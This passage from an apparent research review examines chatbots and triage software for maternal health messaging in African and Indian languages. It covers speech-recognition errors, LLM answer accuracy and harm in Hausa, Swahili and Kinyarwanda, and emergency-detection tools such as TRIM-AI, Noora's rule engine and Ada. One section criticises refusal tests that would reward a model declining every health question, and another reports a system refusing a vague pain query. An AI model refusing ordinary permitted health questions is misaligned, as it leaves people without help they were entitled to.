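| Hausa | 32% | 46% |
| Swahili | 34% | 43% |
| Luganda | 44% | 96% |
| Yoruba | 46% | 90% |
| isiZulu | 48% | 81% |

The researchers work for Intron Health, which makes the system with the best average, so an independent test would be useful. They also told every system the main language of each clip, which a real service might not know. But they counted missing tone marks as errors, even though an LLM could often understand the text without them.

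Error rates can also hide the worst mistakes. In one Swahili clip about building work, a system left out the English phrase "plaster work" all three times and produced a fluent sentence without it. If a mother used an English word for her baby's symptom, the same mistake could remove the symptom with no sign that a word was missing.

That system came from *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a family of Meta models covering more than 1,600 languages. Luganda is one of them, yet the model got 85% of words wrong in mixed Luganda speech. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) also found high error rates in covered languages, testing models on people describing pictures in 19 African languages. The best model that covered all 19 had an average error rate of 52%. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from one language or field, lowered the average to 31.5%, with results ranging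 from 11% for Luganda to 69% for Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana.

The good result for Luganda held only when people described pictures. When they read sentences aloud, the same fine-tuned model got 51% of words wrong. A programme therefore needs to test its software on recordings like those its users will send. It also needs enough computing power, because the most accurate model, running on a single processor thread, took four to five times the length of a recording to transcribe it. At that speed, a 30-second voice note would take more than two minutes.

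More training recordings improve speech recognition, but not equally for every language. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, had an error rate of 99% in Luganda after training on one hour of recordings and 20% after 200 hours. The error rate for Ewe, spoken in Ghana and Togo, was still above 30% after 100 hours. Without such training, the results can be useless. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026), Whisper models had error rates above 100% on Bambara, a major language of Mali.

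None of these tests measured whether a service would still recognise a danger sign in the text. An LLM might work out the meaning despite several errors, or miss an emergency because of a single wrong word. Until a programme has tested this in a given language, it should keep a way for callers to reach a person.

### Designing for the way women write

A woman should be able to change her language at any time by asking in her own words. The change should apply to her scheduled messages as well as the chat, so that she doesn't get two sets of messages. If a nurse registered her, the service should ask her to confirm the language.

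Replies should normally be in the language of the user's latest message. If she mixes languages, the reply can mix them too or use the one she seems to prefer, in everyday words. If she has asked for a particular language, that request should take priority. The woman who chose English because others read her phone would not want the chatbot to switch to isiXhosa after she used a few isiXhosa words.

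When a message mentions a symptom, the chatbot should restate the message in simple terms and ask the woman whether that is right. This matters even more for voice notes, because she can't see which words the software dropped. If the symptom might be a danger sign, the chatbot should advise her to get care before asking.

A programme can't tell from a list of supported languages how well its chatbot understands each one. MomConnect sent messages in 11 languages, but an undated IDinsight page about MomConnect's automated question-answering tool describes support for messages in languages other than English as still being explored. Before offering a language, a programme should test the chatbot on real messages from women who speak it, including messages that mix languages or contain misspellings. The tests need to check both whether its answers are accurate and whether it recognises emergencies,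 since a chatbot may do well at one and badly at the other.

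## Are chatbot answers safe in African languages?

Safety depends mostly on the model. The strongest LLMs still perform well in Swahili and isiZulu, while many smaller ones lose much of their accuracy and sometimes give dangerous advice. The evidence is limited because researchers mostly test in English. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) cites a review of 519 evaluations of LLMs for health from 2022 to 2024, 95% of which were in English.

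A frontier model is one of the most capable LLMs of its time, and health services usually access it over the internet. A small local model can run on an ordinary computer without a connection, so it is attractive where the signal is poor.

### Twelve questions in English and Hausa

Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, mainly in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models 12 health questions in English and Hausa to measure correctness drift, the change in clinical accuracy when someone asks the same question in another language. The questions covered malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, with one question per disease for each of the four types in the table.

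| Question type | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What is the treatment for tuberculosis? | Names the standard six-month course of drugs |
| Emergency | A child with malaria is unable to drink | Sends the child for urgent care |
| Leading question | A tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment | Says no, because stopping early can lead to drug resistance |
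| Traditional remedy | Is a local remedy enough to treat sickle cell disease? | Points to effective treatment without belittling the person |

Two fluent Hausa speakers without clinical qualifications scored all 128 answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial or vague one, 0 for a wrong, missing or unintelligible one, and -1 for a harmful one. For example, recommending chloroquine for malaria counted as harmful because the guidelines prohibit it.

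All five small local models did worse in Hausa than in English, and their average score fell from 1.57 to -0.03. The frontier model, which the researchers accessed through Google's Gemini service, fell from 2.00 to 1.75. Among the local models, Gemma 2 held up best, falling from 1.83 to 0.67, while Qwen 2.5 fell from the same English score to -0.33. Two of the local models had extra medical training, but it gave them no advantage in Hausa, perhaps because the training was in English.

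The comparison with the frontier model is weaker than it appears from these averages, because service errors left that model with only eight answers, four in each language. The study's averages for each disease are consistent only if all eight answers were about tuberculosis. The table therefore separates the two kinds of model.

| Disease and models | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria, five local models | 1.25 | 0.15 |
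| Sickle cell disease, five local models | 1.85 | -0.30 |
| Tuberculosis, five local models | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| Tuberculosis, frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The gap in Hausa is still very large on the same four tuberculosis questions. But the frontier model's score is based on only four answers, three correct and one partially correct. The study therefore doesn't show how this model would respond in Hausa to a mother whose child has malaria and can't drink.

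The local models' scores are more stable because they draw on 60 answers in each language, but those answers all come from the same 12 questions. A badly worded question could therefore lower all five models' scores. At least one question was badly worded. The sickle cell question about traditional remedies used the Yoruba word "agbo", which some models seem to have misunderstood.

### Unusable answers and confidently wrong ones

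The local models failed in different ways. Of the two with medical training, MedGemma ran out of time on most Hausa questions and returned nothing, while BioMistral produced text that the raters could not identify as any language. Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa and which few people in northern Nigeria understand. Gemma 2 often refused to answer.

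Some chatbot answers are obviously useless to the user, such as a blank reply or a Swahili reply to a question in Hausa. The user may then ask someone else. Software can also catch many of these answers and send a prewritten Hausa message instead, with a number to call.

Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers more often. A fluent reply that tells a tuberculosis patient to stop taking the drugs looks like any other reply, and the people most likely to ask are the least able to spot the mistake. Gabriel and colleagues propose separately measuring the share of answers that are clinically wrong but confident and without any caution.

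An average score doesn't show this distinction. A model that gave no answer to any question would score 0, and so would a much more dangerous model that gave one correct answer for every two harmful ones.

### When is an answer harmful?

The two raters largely agreed on whether answers were correct, but not on which were harmful. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.70 for correctness and only 0.22 for harm. The raters gave the same verdict on harm for 83% of answers, but two people who rarely flag an answer as harmful will agree most of the time by chance.

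The two raters disagreed on 22 answers, nearly always because the first saw harm and the second didn't. According to the study, nearly all of these were garbled or evasive Hausa replies to emergencies. The second rater apparently counted an answer as harmful only if it contained bad advice, while the first also counted a garbled reply as harmful if it failed to tell a sick child's mother to get help.

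The researchers then adopted a rule that failing to give urgent advice in an emergency counts as harm, even if the reply is gibberish, but gibberish in reply to other questions doesn't. This lowered the local models' harm rate in Hausa from 38% to 25%, or from 23 answers to 15. The fall suggests that the first rater had also flagged some garbled replies to ordinary questions. Some of the 22 must have been such replies, because the study contains only 16 Hausa answers to emergencies.

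The second rater's standard would give a much lower rate. Judging from the agreement figures, this rater seems to have flagged only about four of the 128 answers, which would put the local models' Hausa rate at 7% or less. The first rater flagged 5% in English.

The researchers' rule is reasonable for a health service, since a mother who gets gibberish in an emergency loses time. But they wrote it after seeing the disagreement, so the 25% figure reflects their judgement about how to count and is not a more precise measurement. A programme should report bad advice and missing urgent advice separately because they require different safeguards.

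### Larger tests in other African languages

Larger tests support the main finding. In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in nine languages, including Swahili and isiZulu, using translations corrected by medical experts. In one part, models answered multiple-choice questions or judged whether one medical statement followed from another. Their average accuracy was 15 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 29 points lower in isiZulu.

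The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged between 79% and 84% across Swahili, isiZulu and Thai, at most 5.5 points below their average in larger languages. No other model averaged more than 60% across those three languages. As in the Hausa study, medical training didn't close the gap.

Ten of the models also wrote answers to open questions. About 17% of the replies in Swahili and 31% of those in isiZulu were in the wrong language or mixed languages. Some of the mixing may be harmless, since many users mix languages themselves. Poor medical vocabulary was more common, appearing in 50% of Swahili replies and 64% of isiZulu ones. Another LLM scored the replies, and the researchers checked its scores against doctors' only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Its scores matched the doctors' well in Thai but badly in Japanese, so their accuracy in African languages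 is uncertain.

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 models in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. Nearly all the models did clearly worse in these four African languages, and Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu were hard for every model.

Accuracy can also fall in local varieties of English. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, gave two small models 20 descriptions of patients and asked whether each had COVID-19, another pneumonia or neither. Llama 3.1 was right in 80% of cases in standard English, 65% in Nigerian Pidgin and 60% in English with Yoruba features. N-ATLAS, a model built for Nigerian languages, scored 85%, 55% and 75% respectively. With only 20 cases, the drop in Pidgin amounts to three patients for Llama and six for N-ATLAS. Still, a programme can't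 assume that a model built for Nigeria will correctly interpret the way Nigerians describe their symptoms.

For Amharic and Twi, the closest evidence covers parts of a chatbot rather than its answers. Many chatbots search a library of approved documents before they reply. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested how well search tools find the right health documents, on a scale from 0 to 1. One tool adapted to African languages scored 0.59 in English, 0.43 in Amharic, 0.39 in Twi and 0.30 in Yoruba. If the search finds the wrong document, even a good model may give a wrong answer. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) covers adolescent health in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe, but tests only whether software transcribes speech correctly.

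Most of these tests translate a question but keep the original answer, which assumes that the right answer is the same everywhere. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether answers should stay the same or be adapted to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adapting them, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were split. The team found no study of which approach serves patients better.

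Choosing treatment guidelines is easier for a phone health programme because it knows which country it serves. It can use that country's guidelines in every language, as the Hausa study did. Language alone does not reliably identify the country, since a question in Swahili could come from Kenya or Tanzania, and the two may recommend different treatments.

### Questions from Rwandan health workers

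The most encouraging results come from Rwanda. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses accepted 5,609 of the 7,143 recordings. Five LLMs, 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the questions.

Senior Rwandan doctors then rated the answers to 506 questions, 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda. They scored each answer out of 5 on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, missing information, possible harm and fit with local conditions.

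| Model | Average score in English |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

All five models scored higher than the local clinicians, and Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points above the general practitioners. In Kinyarwanda, four models' scores fell by an average of only 0.15 points and were still above the clinicians'. The fifth, Meditron, was trained on medical data but couldn't produce usable Kinyarwanda.

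This drop is far smaller than the one in Hausa, probably because the Rwandan study used much stronger models. The set-up also helped. The health workers had learned to give the patient's age, symptoms and history, and nurses rejected about a fifth of the questions, including those with too little detail. Linguists corrected every transcript. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which uses the same data, adds that the models' instructions were in English even when the question was in Kinyarwanda. A mother texting a chatbot may send only a few misspelt words, which give the model much less information than the questions in the study.

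The size of the models' lead is also uncertain. The raters seemed to prefer long, structured answers, and the clinicians wrote short ones. General practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including what mattered. A doctor paid per question may write less than one talking to a colleague. Different questions were rated in English and Kinyarwanda, so the 0.15-point drop, unlike the Hausa result, doesn't come from a matched comparison. Even a model with a high average score may give a few dangerous answers.

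The price difference is harder to dispute. An LLM's answer cost about $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, because models need more computation to write the same content in Kinyarwanda. A nurse's answer cost $3.80 and a general practitioner's $5.43. But checking the LLM's answers costs far more than generating them. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, reviewing every answer would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its raters.

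### When extra training makes a model worse

Fine-tuning on local health data can make small models better or worse. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs WhatsApp chatbots for mothers, fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1, one for maternal health and one for vaccination. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) compared each with the original model on 100 questions. Two Nigerian doctors rated the answers from 1 to 5 and flagged serious problems.

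| | Maternal health | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, before and after | 4.07 → 4.27 | 4.25 → 4.03 |
| Medical errors | 4 → 3 | 4 → 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 → 3 | 3 → 15 |
| Advice that didn't suit the setting | 2 → 1 | 6 → 16 |
| Training examples | Over 36,000 | Over 9,000 |
| Share written or curated by clinicians | About 32% | None |

The average ratings changed by only about 5% in each direction, while safety concerns about vaccination rose by 400%, so a programme that looked only at the averages would miss most of the problem. About two-thirds of these safety concerns involved the cold chain, which keeps vaccines cold until use. One doctor noted that the model gave too little weight to how quickly a mixed vaccine must be used in a power cut. That mistake matters more to a vaccinator than to a parent, but it could also harm a parent if a health worker relied on the same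 chatbot.

The training data is the likely cause. GPT-4o wrote about 89% of the vaccination examples by turning web pages into questions and answers, and clinicians wrote none of the vaccination examples. Errors or gaps in that text could have passed into the new model. However, the maternal health dataset was also four times as large, so the study can't separate the effects of data quality and quantity. Training a second vaccination model on the same number of clinician-written examples would help separate them.

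Both doctors worked for HelpMum and co-authored the study, so the developers were in effect rating their own models. They didn't know which model had written each answer, which limits bias, and they reported a bad result for one of their products. A bigger limitation is that LLMs wrote the test questions. The researchers also left Nigerian Pidgin and local languages for future work, so the improvement in maternal health may not carry over to Hausa or Yoruba.

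### Why refusal tests miss wrong answers

When a mother asks a health chatbot how to treat her child's fever, the danger is that the answer will be wrong. Many safety tests instead ask a model for something harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, and check whether it refuses. Researchers have found that models refuse less reliably in languages with little training data. This is a weakness, but we can learn little from it about how accurately a chatbot answers ordinary health questions.

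A refusal test can reward the wrong behaviour. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score while leaving a child with malaria without help. The test also wouldn't penalise a model for telling a tuberculosis patient to stop treatment, because the patient's question was harmless. Models also rarely refuse medical questions. In Chen and colleagues' test, none of the four commercial models they checked refused more than 2% of open questions in any language.

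For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another LLM rated 21% of the 2,976 Nigerian health conversations as high-risk. One of the researchers read 36 of these and found wrong or harmful advice in 19. Seven failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the problem was.

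Newer models weren't reliably safer. The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in Nigeria and India. The researchers suggest that newer models may refuse fewer questions, which would give them more chances to be wrong. People may also have asked the newer models harder questions.

The rating also depended on what the user had said before. Among conversations with useful earlier history, about a quarter of those that looked safe on their own were rated high-risk once the LLM judge was given information about the person's illnesses or medicines. These ratings don't measure actual harm, and the users were paid volunteers from an online work platform. The study compares countries, not languages, so it can't show whether Nigerians get worse answers in Hausa than in English.

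### A frontier model or one that works offline?

An LLM can reply by SMS, as in PROMPTS, so a woman with a basic phone and a signal can use a frontier model. Basic phones can't run an LLM themselves, so an offline model mainly helps someone who has a good phone or laptop but no signal, such as a health worker on a home visit.

Cost is a weak reason to choose a small model. Answering PROMPTS's 15,000 daily questions would cost about $66 a day at the Rwandan study's price for an answer in Kinyarwanda. A live service would cost more because it must also send the model instructions and earlier messages.

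Privacy and control are better reasons. With a frontier model, women's messages about HIV or abortion usually go to an outside company, which can change or withdraw the model. The company's service can also fail, as it did in the Hausa study, where the frontier model returned only a third of its answers because of errors.

A programme can also run a large open model on its own server. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best open model averaged 74.7% across 12 languages, close to the best commercial model's 77.3%. But eight of the 12 were larger languages such as English and Chinese, so a programme would still need to check the result in Yoruba or isiZulu.

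Small models are also improving. All five models in the Hausa study were released by mid-2025. Yang's team raised one small model's average score from 44% to 62% by fine-tuning it in all 12 languages, although they trained and tested it on similar kinds of questions.

A small model that does well in English could also be paired with a translator, but the translator has to be good. In the Rwandan study, linguists left only 21% of translations by a specialised local tool unchanged, compared with about 96% of GPT-4o's. An offline service with a weak translator could turn a correct English answer into a wrong one.

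Gabriel and colleagues advise against relying on non-frontier models for clinical advice in a language nobody has tested them in. The same caution should apply to frontier models, since four Hausa answers about tuberculosis are too few to approve one for general use.

Where there is no signal, a small model that hasn't passed such a test could choose from Hausa texts written by clinicians instead of writing its own answers. It might still choose the wrong text, so the programme would have to test how well it matches texts to questions, and every reply should list the danger signs.

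## Can urgent messages be picked out in time?

Between October 2016 and July 2017, the MomConnect helpdesk received 65,768 messages, or about 250 a day. Four full-time staff at South Africa's health department answered them, choosing from 114 standard replies or writing their own. They had no system for marking urgent messages. An audit published in 2018 checked how well this worked, and its results are a baseline for judging software that picks out urgent messages.

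The auditors scored the replies to 481 randomly chosen messages and judged 16.6% incomplete or inappropriate and 2.1% incorrect. The median wait for a reply was 4 hours, which is quick enough for a question about vitamins but far too slow for heavy bleeding. The auditors did not measure medical emergencies separately, so staff may have spotted and answered those sooner. They also sampled only English messages, so women who wrote in isiZulu or Sesotho may have had better or worse service.

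### Reports of violence and mistreatment

In a separate check for one kind of serious message, the auditors searched for English keywords and read every message that staff had labelled as a complaint. They found 32 reports of mistreatment at clinics and 39 of violence by partners or relatives.

| Messages | Number | Median wait | Satisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 481 | 4.0 hours | 81% |
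| Partner or family violence | 39 | 2.0 hours | 87% |
| Mistreatment at a clinic | 32 | 13.1 hours | 75%* |

*Includes 19 further complaints about poor service.

With so few reports, these differences could be due to chance, but the helpdesk clearly did not give these women priority. Of the 32 who reported mistreatment at a clinic, 23 got a standard reply promising to log the complaint with the health department and the clinic. Staff told three women to go back to the clinic that had mistreated them.

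The true number of cases was probably much higher, since 3.6% of women in Mobile WACh NEO reported recent violence by a partner. The countries and methods differ, but the national service received only 39 reports in nearly nine months, which suggests that few affected women wrote to the helpdesk about it, at least in English.

Faster sorting alone would not have solved the problem, because complaints then went to clinics that usually investigated themselves. MEASURE Evaluation's *Assessment of the Effectiveness of the MomConnect Helpdesk* (2018) describes interviews with six provincial and district officials. Local coordinators passed each complaint to the clinic concerned, which had 10 days to investigate. The deadline came up only twice in the six interviews, and one provincial official did not know it existed. None of the six had been trained to handle complaints.

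A chatbot could easily repeat these mistakes. "Please visit your nearest clinic" is a safe default reply for most symptoms, but a bad one for a woman reporting that a nurse there slapped her. She needs someone outside the clinic to take up her complaint, and somewhere else to get care in the meantime.

### Why 85% accuracy can mean very little

The auditors also tested whether a naive Bayes classifier could sort the messages. This simple program learns from messages people have already labelled by counting how often each word appears under each label. For a new message, it combines these frequencies with how common each label is and picks the most probable label. A word like "thank", for example, makes the compliment label more probable.

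The method works with mixed languages if it has enough examples, because it treats each word separately. But it ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "No bleeding, baby moves" from "bleeding, baby no moves", which contains the same words.

The classifier's label matched the staff's for 85.4% of 12,536 test messages. However, 82.4% of these messages had the label "question", so labelling every message "question" would have produced only about 375 fewer matches.

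The labels were also unsuitable for finding emergencies because they described the type of message, such as a question, a compliment or a request to change language. A woman asking about avocados and a woman asking whether heavy bleeding is normal would both have been labelled "question".

The auditors were encouraged that the classifier rarely applied an uncommon label by mistake. For every label except "question", it wrongly applied the label to at most 2% of the messages that should not have had it. This is less reassuring when a label is very rare. Complaints made up about 0.5% of all messages, or roughly 70 in a test set of this size. Wrongly flagging 2% of the other messages would add about 250 false complaints, more than three for each real one.

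### How PROMPTS learned to rank messages

Jacaranda at first used software to translate every message into English and then classify the translation. In June 2022 it introduced a replacement, TRIM-AI. Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe it in detail in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*.

The developers started with a language model trained on text in 100 languages. They trained it further on about 940,000 PROMPTS messages so it would learn how women mix English and Swahili. They then taught it to recognise 58 topics, such as bleeding or back pain, using messages that helpdesk staff had sorted by topic.

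TRIM-AI estimates how likely each new message is to be about each topic. It then averages the risk scores that experts gave the topics, weighted by these probabilities. Staff see the messages in order of risk.

This average can hide a possible emergency. Suppose, for illustration, that headaches score 4 and bleeding scores 10. A message with a 70% chance of being about a headache and a 30% chance of being about bleeding would score 5.8, so it would rank below a message that was certainly about a problem scoring 6. A separate rule could send any message with more than a small chance of a danger sign to the top.

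TRIM-AI's main result was an F1 score of 0.774, compared with 0.671 for the translation system. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of messages needing a flag that received one. A perfect score is 1. This score is an average over all 58 topics, so it reflects performance on teething and clinic appointments as well as bleeding.

Precision for bleeding rose from 60% to 78%, so when TRIM-AI labelled a message as bleeding, it was usually right. Zhang's team do not report what share of all bleeding messages it recognised, which matters more for safety.

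When the model was more than 75% confident about a message's topic, PROMPTS immediately sent a fixed reply that clinicians had checked, then asked the woman whether it answered her question. PROMPTS closed her case if she said yes, and sent it to the helpdesk if she said anything else or didn't reply.

For two weeks, Jacaranda randomly assigned 5,323 messages to the old or new system. Women found the new system's replies more helpful on several topics, especially jaundice in newborns. A senior official credited the automatic replies with cutting the helpdesk's workload by about 12%.

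Treating silence as a "no" is a good safeguard, since a woman in trouble may be unable to reply. Relying on a "yes" is riskier, because a mother can say whether a reply answered her question but may not know whether it was right. If the software mistook a danger sign for a common complaint, she could accept the reassuring answer and close her own case.

### What PROMPTS uses now

The LLM that replaced TRIM-AI still passes high-risk cases to helpdesk staff, according to AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI*. The Global Health Network reports that Jacaranda has also developed software that combines clinical information with women's earlier messages, so that the helpdesk can contact those at high risk before they report a problem.

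These descriptions do not include the share of emergency messages that the current system correctly identifies. Williams describes a monitoring score that includes the share of incoming messages the helpdesk has resolved. A growing backlog would lower this share, but a message about a danger sign that the system answered as a routine question would not, because it would presumably count as resolved.

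### Two Indian designs

Two Indian teams published more detailed tests of WhatsApp services in 2026. Both services receive short messages in several languages, as African services do, but they divide the work between software and clinicians differently.

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks messages for urgency before an LLM can answer them. It looks first for explicit warning signs and then for phrases with a similar meaning. It also takes the stage of pregnancy into account, so a severe headache with blurred vision counts as a crisis during pregnancy but as a same-day problem after birth. If a message seems urgent, the system sends a reply written by experts. Otherwise the LLM writes an answer from approved documents, and it can still advise urgent care if it detects a danger that the first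 check missed.

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month. The system translates each message into English and uses an LLM to pick out symptoms from a list of 184. It then applies 231 rules written by clinicians, rather than the LLM's judgement, to determine whether the case is an emergency. For example, a baby moving less is an emergency in the second or third trimester, but not in the first.

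| | Jha and colleagues | Jagga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages | 150, based on invented patients | 427 real ones |
| Emergencies among them | 90 | 147 |
| Emergency recall | 86.7% | 81.0% |
| Non-emergencies flagged | 15% | About 26% |
| Flagged messages that were emergencies | 89.7% | 62.0% |
| Who receives the result | The user | A nurse |

The higher recall in the first column does not show that Jha's design is better, because invented patients usually have clear symptoms, while real messages can leave out the detail that matters. Even doctors find real messages hard to judge. The two clinicians who labelled Noora's messages disagreed on 17% of them.

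Jha's system recognised 43 of 45 emergencies that needed immediate care, but only 35 of 45 that needed care the same day. When the team ran it on 781 real questions, it sent an emergency reply to four, and experts agreed with all four. It also refused 13 questions as outside its scope, including a vague description of pain that could have been serious. The experts checked every question that had triggered a fixed reply but reviewed only a small sample of the rest, so the share of urgent real messages that the system caught is unknown.

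The expert-written replies were only in English, although women also wrote in Hindi and Assamese. A woman could therefore get ordinary advice in her own language but an emergency warning in one she couldn't read. Jha's team recommended translating the replies before launch.

Noora's earlier system, which gave an LLM a simple list of danger signs, recognised only 56.5% of emergencies. Giving the same LLM the clinicians' detailed rules raised this to 83.7%. Moving the final decision from the LLM to a separate rule engine did not increase the share recognised, but it made mistakes easier to find and correct.

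One woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The LLM correctly identified severe hypertension, but the rule for flagging it as an emergency applied only to women already registered as high-risk, so the system missed it. A clinician could read the rule, see the mistake and widen it without retraining anything. Clinicians added 48 rules in the first months after the system went live in June 2026.

Khullar and colleagues tested LLMs on Indian messages typed in Roman letters and found that models often interpreted a message correctly but assigned the wrong urgency label, which is another reason to separate the two steps. A rule engine avoids that mistake, but it cannot detect an emergency that nobody has written a rule for. It can also go wrong if the service has an old due date on file or if two women share a phone.

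By the time of the report, the new system had flagged 18.7% of 152,421 real messages, and nurses had marked 17.8% of these alerts as false. In the earlier test, 38% of alerts were false. The new rules may account for some of the improvement, but busy nurses may also leave some false alerts unmarked. Nurses also reported no rise in missed emergencies. At Noora they handle the unflagged messages too, so they have a second chance to notice a danger sign, which they would not have if a chatbot answered those messages by itself.

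### Emergencies mistaken for less urgent problems

Misjudging an emergency as slightly less urgent is a common mistake. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested six small or inexpensive LLMs on 300 messages to an online doctor service. Four leading models recognised between 42% and 65% of the 26 emergencies, and labelled all the emergencies they missed as needing a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours.

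Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an independent test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool launched in January 2026, made the same kind of mistake. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, according to Medical Economics. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly, but told some patients with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

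A newborn who has stopped feeding may not survive that long. A service could catch more of these cases by sending messages at both levels of urgency to a nurse immediately, but the extra alerts would often be false. When two models in Zhou and Li's test agreed that a message needed review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

### A symptom checker inside MomConnect

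MomConnect has also used Ada, a symptom checker that advises women how soon they need care. Ada's maker says it calculates probabilities from a medical knowledge base that experts maintain. Ada does not rely on an LLM to write free-form answers.

In *Can Mobile Health Tools Increase Safe Health-Seeking Behaviour?*, 968 women said what they planned to do about their symptoms, used Ada, and reported a week later what they had done. A panel of doctors reviewed randomly selected cases and judged Ada's advice safe in 98.4% of them. *Supplementary Appendix SAFEMOM study* gives the number of reviewed cases as 184, so the panel judged the advice unsafe in three. With a sample this size, the true rate of unsafe advice could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 4.7%.

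This is a good result, but it doesn't measure the share of emergencies that Ada caught. Flu was the most common diagnosis that women later reported, and most advice about flu is safe. If only 10 of the 184 women had emergencies, Ada could have missed three of them and still scored 98.4%. The study's abstract and supplement do not give the number of emergencies.

The result also provides little evidence about babies, because only nine of the 184 cases concerned a child. Outside the study, 21% of the people who used Ada on MomConnect were asking about one. Syfrah's *NCT06790069* (2025), a copy of the study's registration, shows that participants had to be adults who could complete the assessment in English on WhatsApp. Ada may work less well for teenagers and for women who write in other languages.

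After using Ada, 44.8% of women changed their plans. At first, 17% planned to seek care, and a week later 43% had done so, according to Ada Health's *More Than Half of Pregnant Women and Mothers Who Received Treatment* (2026). There was no comparison group, so some women may have sought care because their symptoms got worse, not because of Ada.

Nineteen women reported a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Ada Health describes these cases as hypertensive disorders of pregnancy, a leading cause of maternal death in South Africa, and says seven of the women went into hospital. Some of the women may have received treatment because of the tool, but the study cannot show how many would have sought care without it.

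Ada also advised some women to seek less care. Ada Health's *Enhancing maternal health outcomes* reports that about 11% of those who had planned to seek care chose to look after themselves at home instead. The company presents this as a saving for clinics, but a mistake would be most dangerous in this group.

Ada Health sponsored the study and registered it 17 months after the last participant had finished. Registering a study before it starts makes it harder to choose the most flattering results afterwards.

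### How many alerts would there be?

Even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare. The following example combines published figures with assumptions:

- The service receives 1.1 million messages a month, the figure that Zhang and colleagues give for PROMPTS.
- 1% of messages are urgent, which is an assumption.
- The system recognises 86.7% of urgent messages, as in Jha's test.
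- It wrongly flags 5% of the others. This is an optimistic assumption, since Jha's system flagged 15%.

Of the 11,000 urgent messages, the system would flag about 9,540 and miss about 1,460. It would also flag 54,450 of the 1,089,000 non-urgent messages. Nurses would therefore receive about 64,000 alerts, of which only 15% would be for urgent messages.

The 1.1 million messages probably include many short replies to reminders as well as questions. The table therefore repeats the calculation with 450,000 messages a month, based on the 15,000 questions a day that PROMPTS now receives. The last column assumes 18 nurses, the size of the PROMPTS team, each working 40 hours a week only on alerts.

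| Messages a month | False-alarm rate | Missed emergencies | Alerts | Alerts that are real | Nurse time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 5% | 1,460 | 64,000 | 15% | 3 minutes |
| 1.1 million | 15% | 1,460 | 173,000 | 6% | 1 minute |
| 450,000 | 5% | 600 | 26,000 | 15% | 7 minutes |
| 450,000 | 15% | 600 | 71,000 | 6% | 3 minutes |

False alarms account for most of the workload. In the first row, catching every emergency would add 1,460 alerts, while raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% would add almost 109,000. PROMPTS actually flags about 1,050 messages a day, close to the 870 a day in the third row, but this does not show that its recall is similar.

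The share of urgent messages matters just as much. If nurses' corrections at Noora are accurate, at least 15% of messages there are emergencies, perhaps because many families write soon after leaving hospital. With a share that high, most alerts are real. The same software may not be as precise in a general pregnancy service, where a smaller share of messages is probably urgent.

The estimate of missed emergencies is also uncertain, because Jha's test contained only 90 emergencies. The true recall on similar messages could plausibly be from 78% to 92%. In the first row, that would mean about 900 to 2,400 missed emergencies a month.

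### Who would answer, and when?

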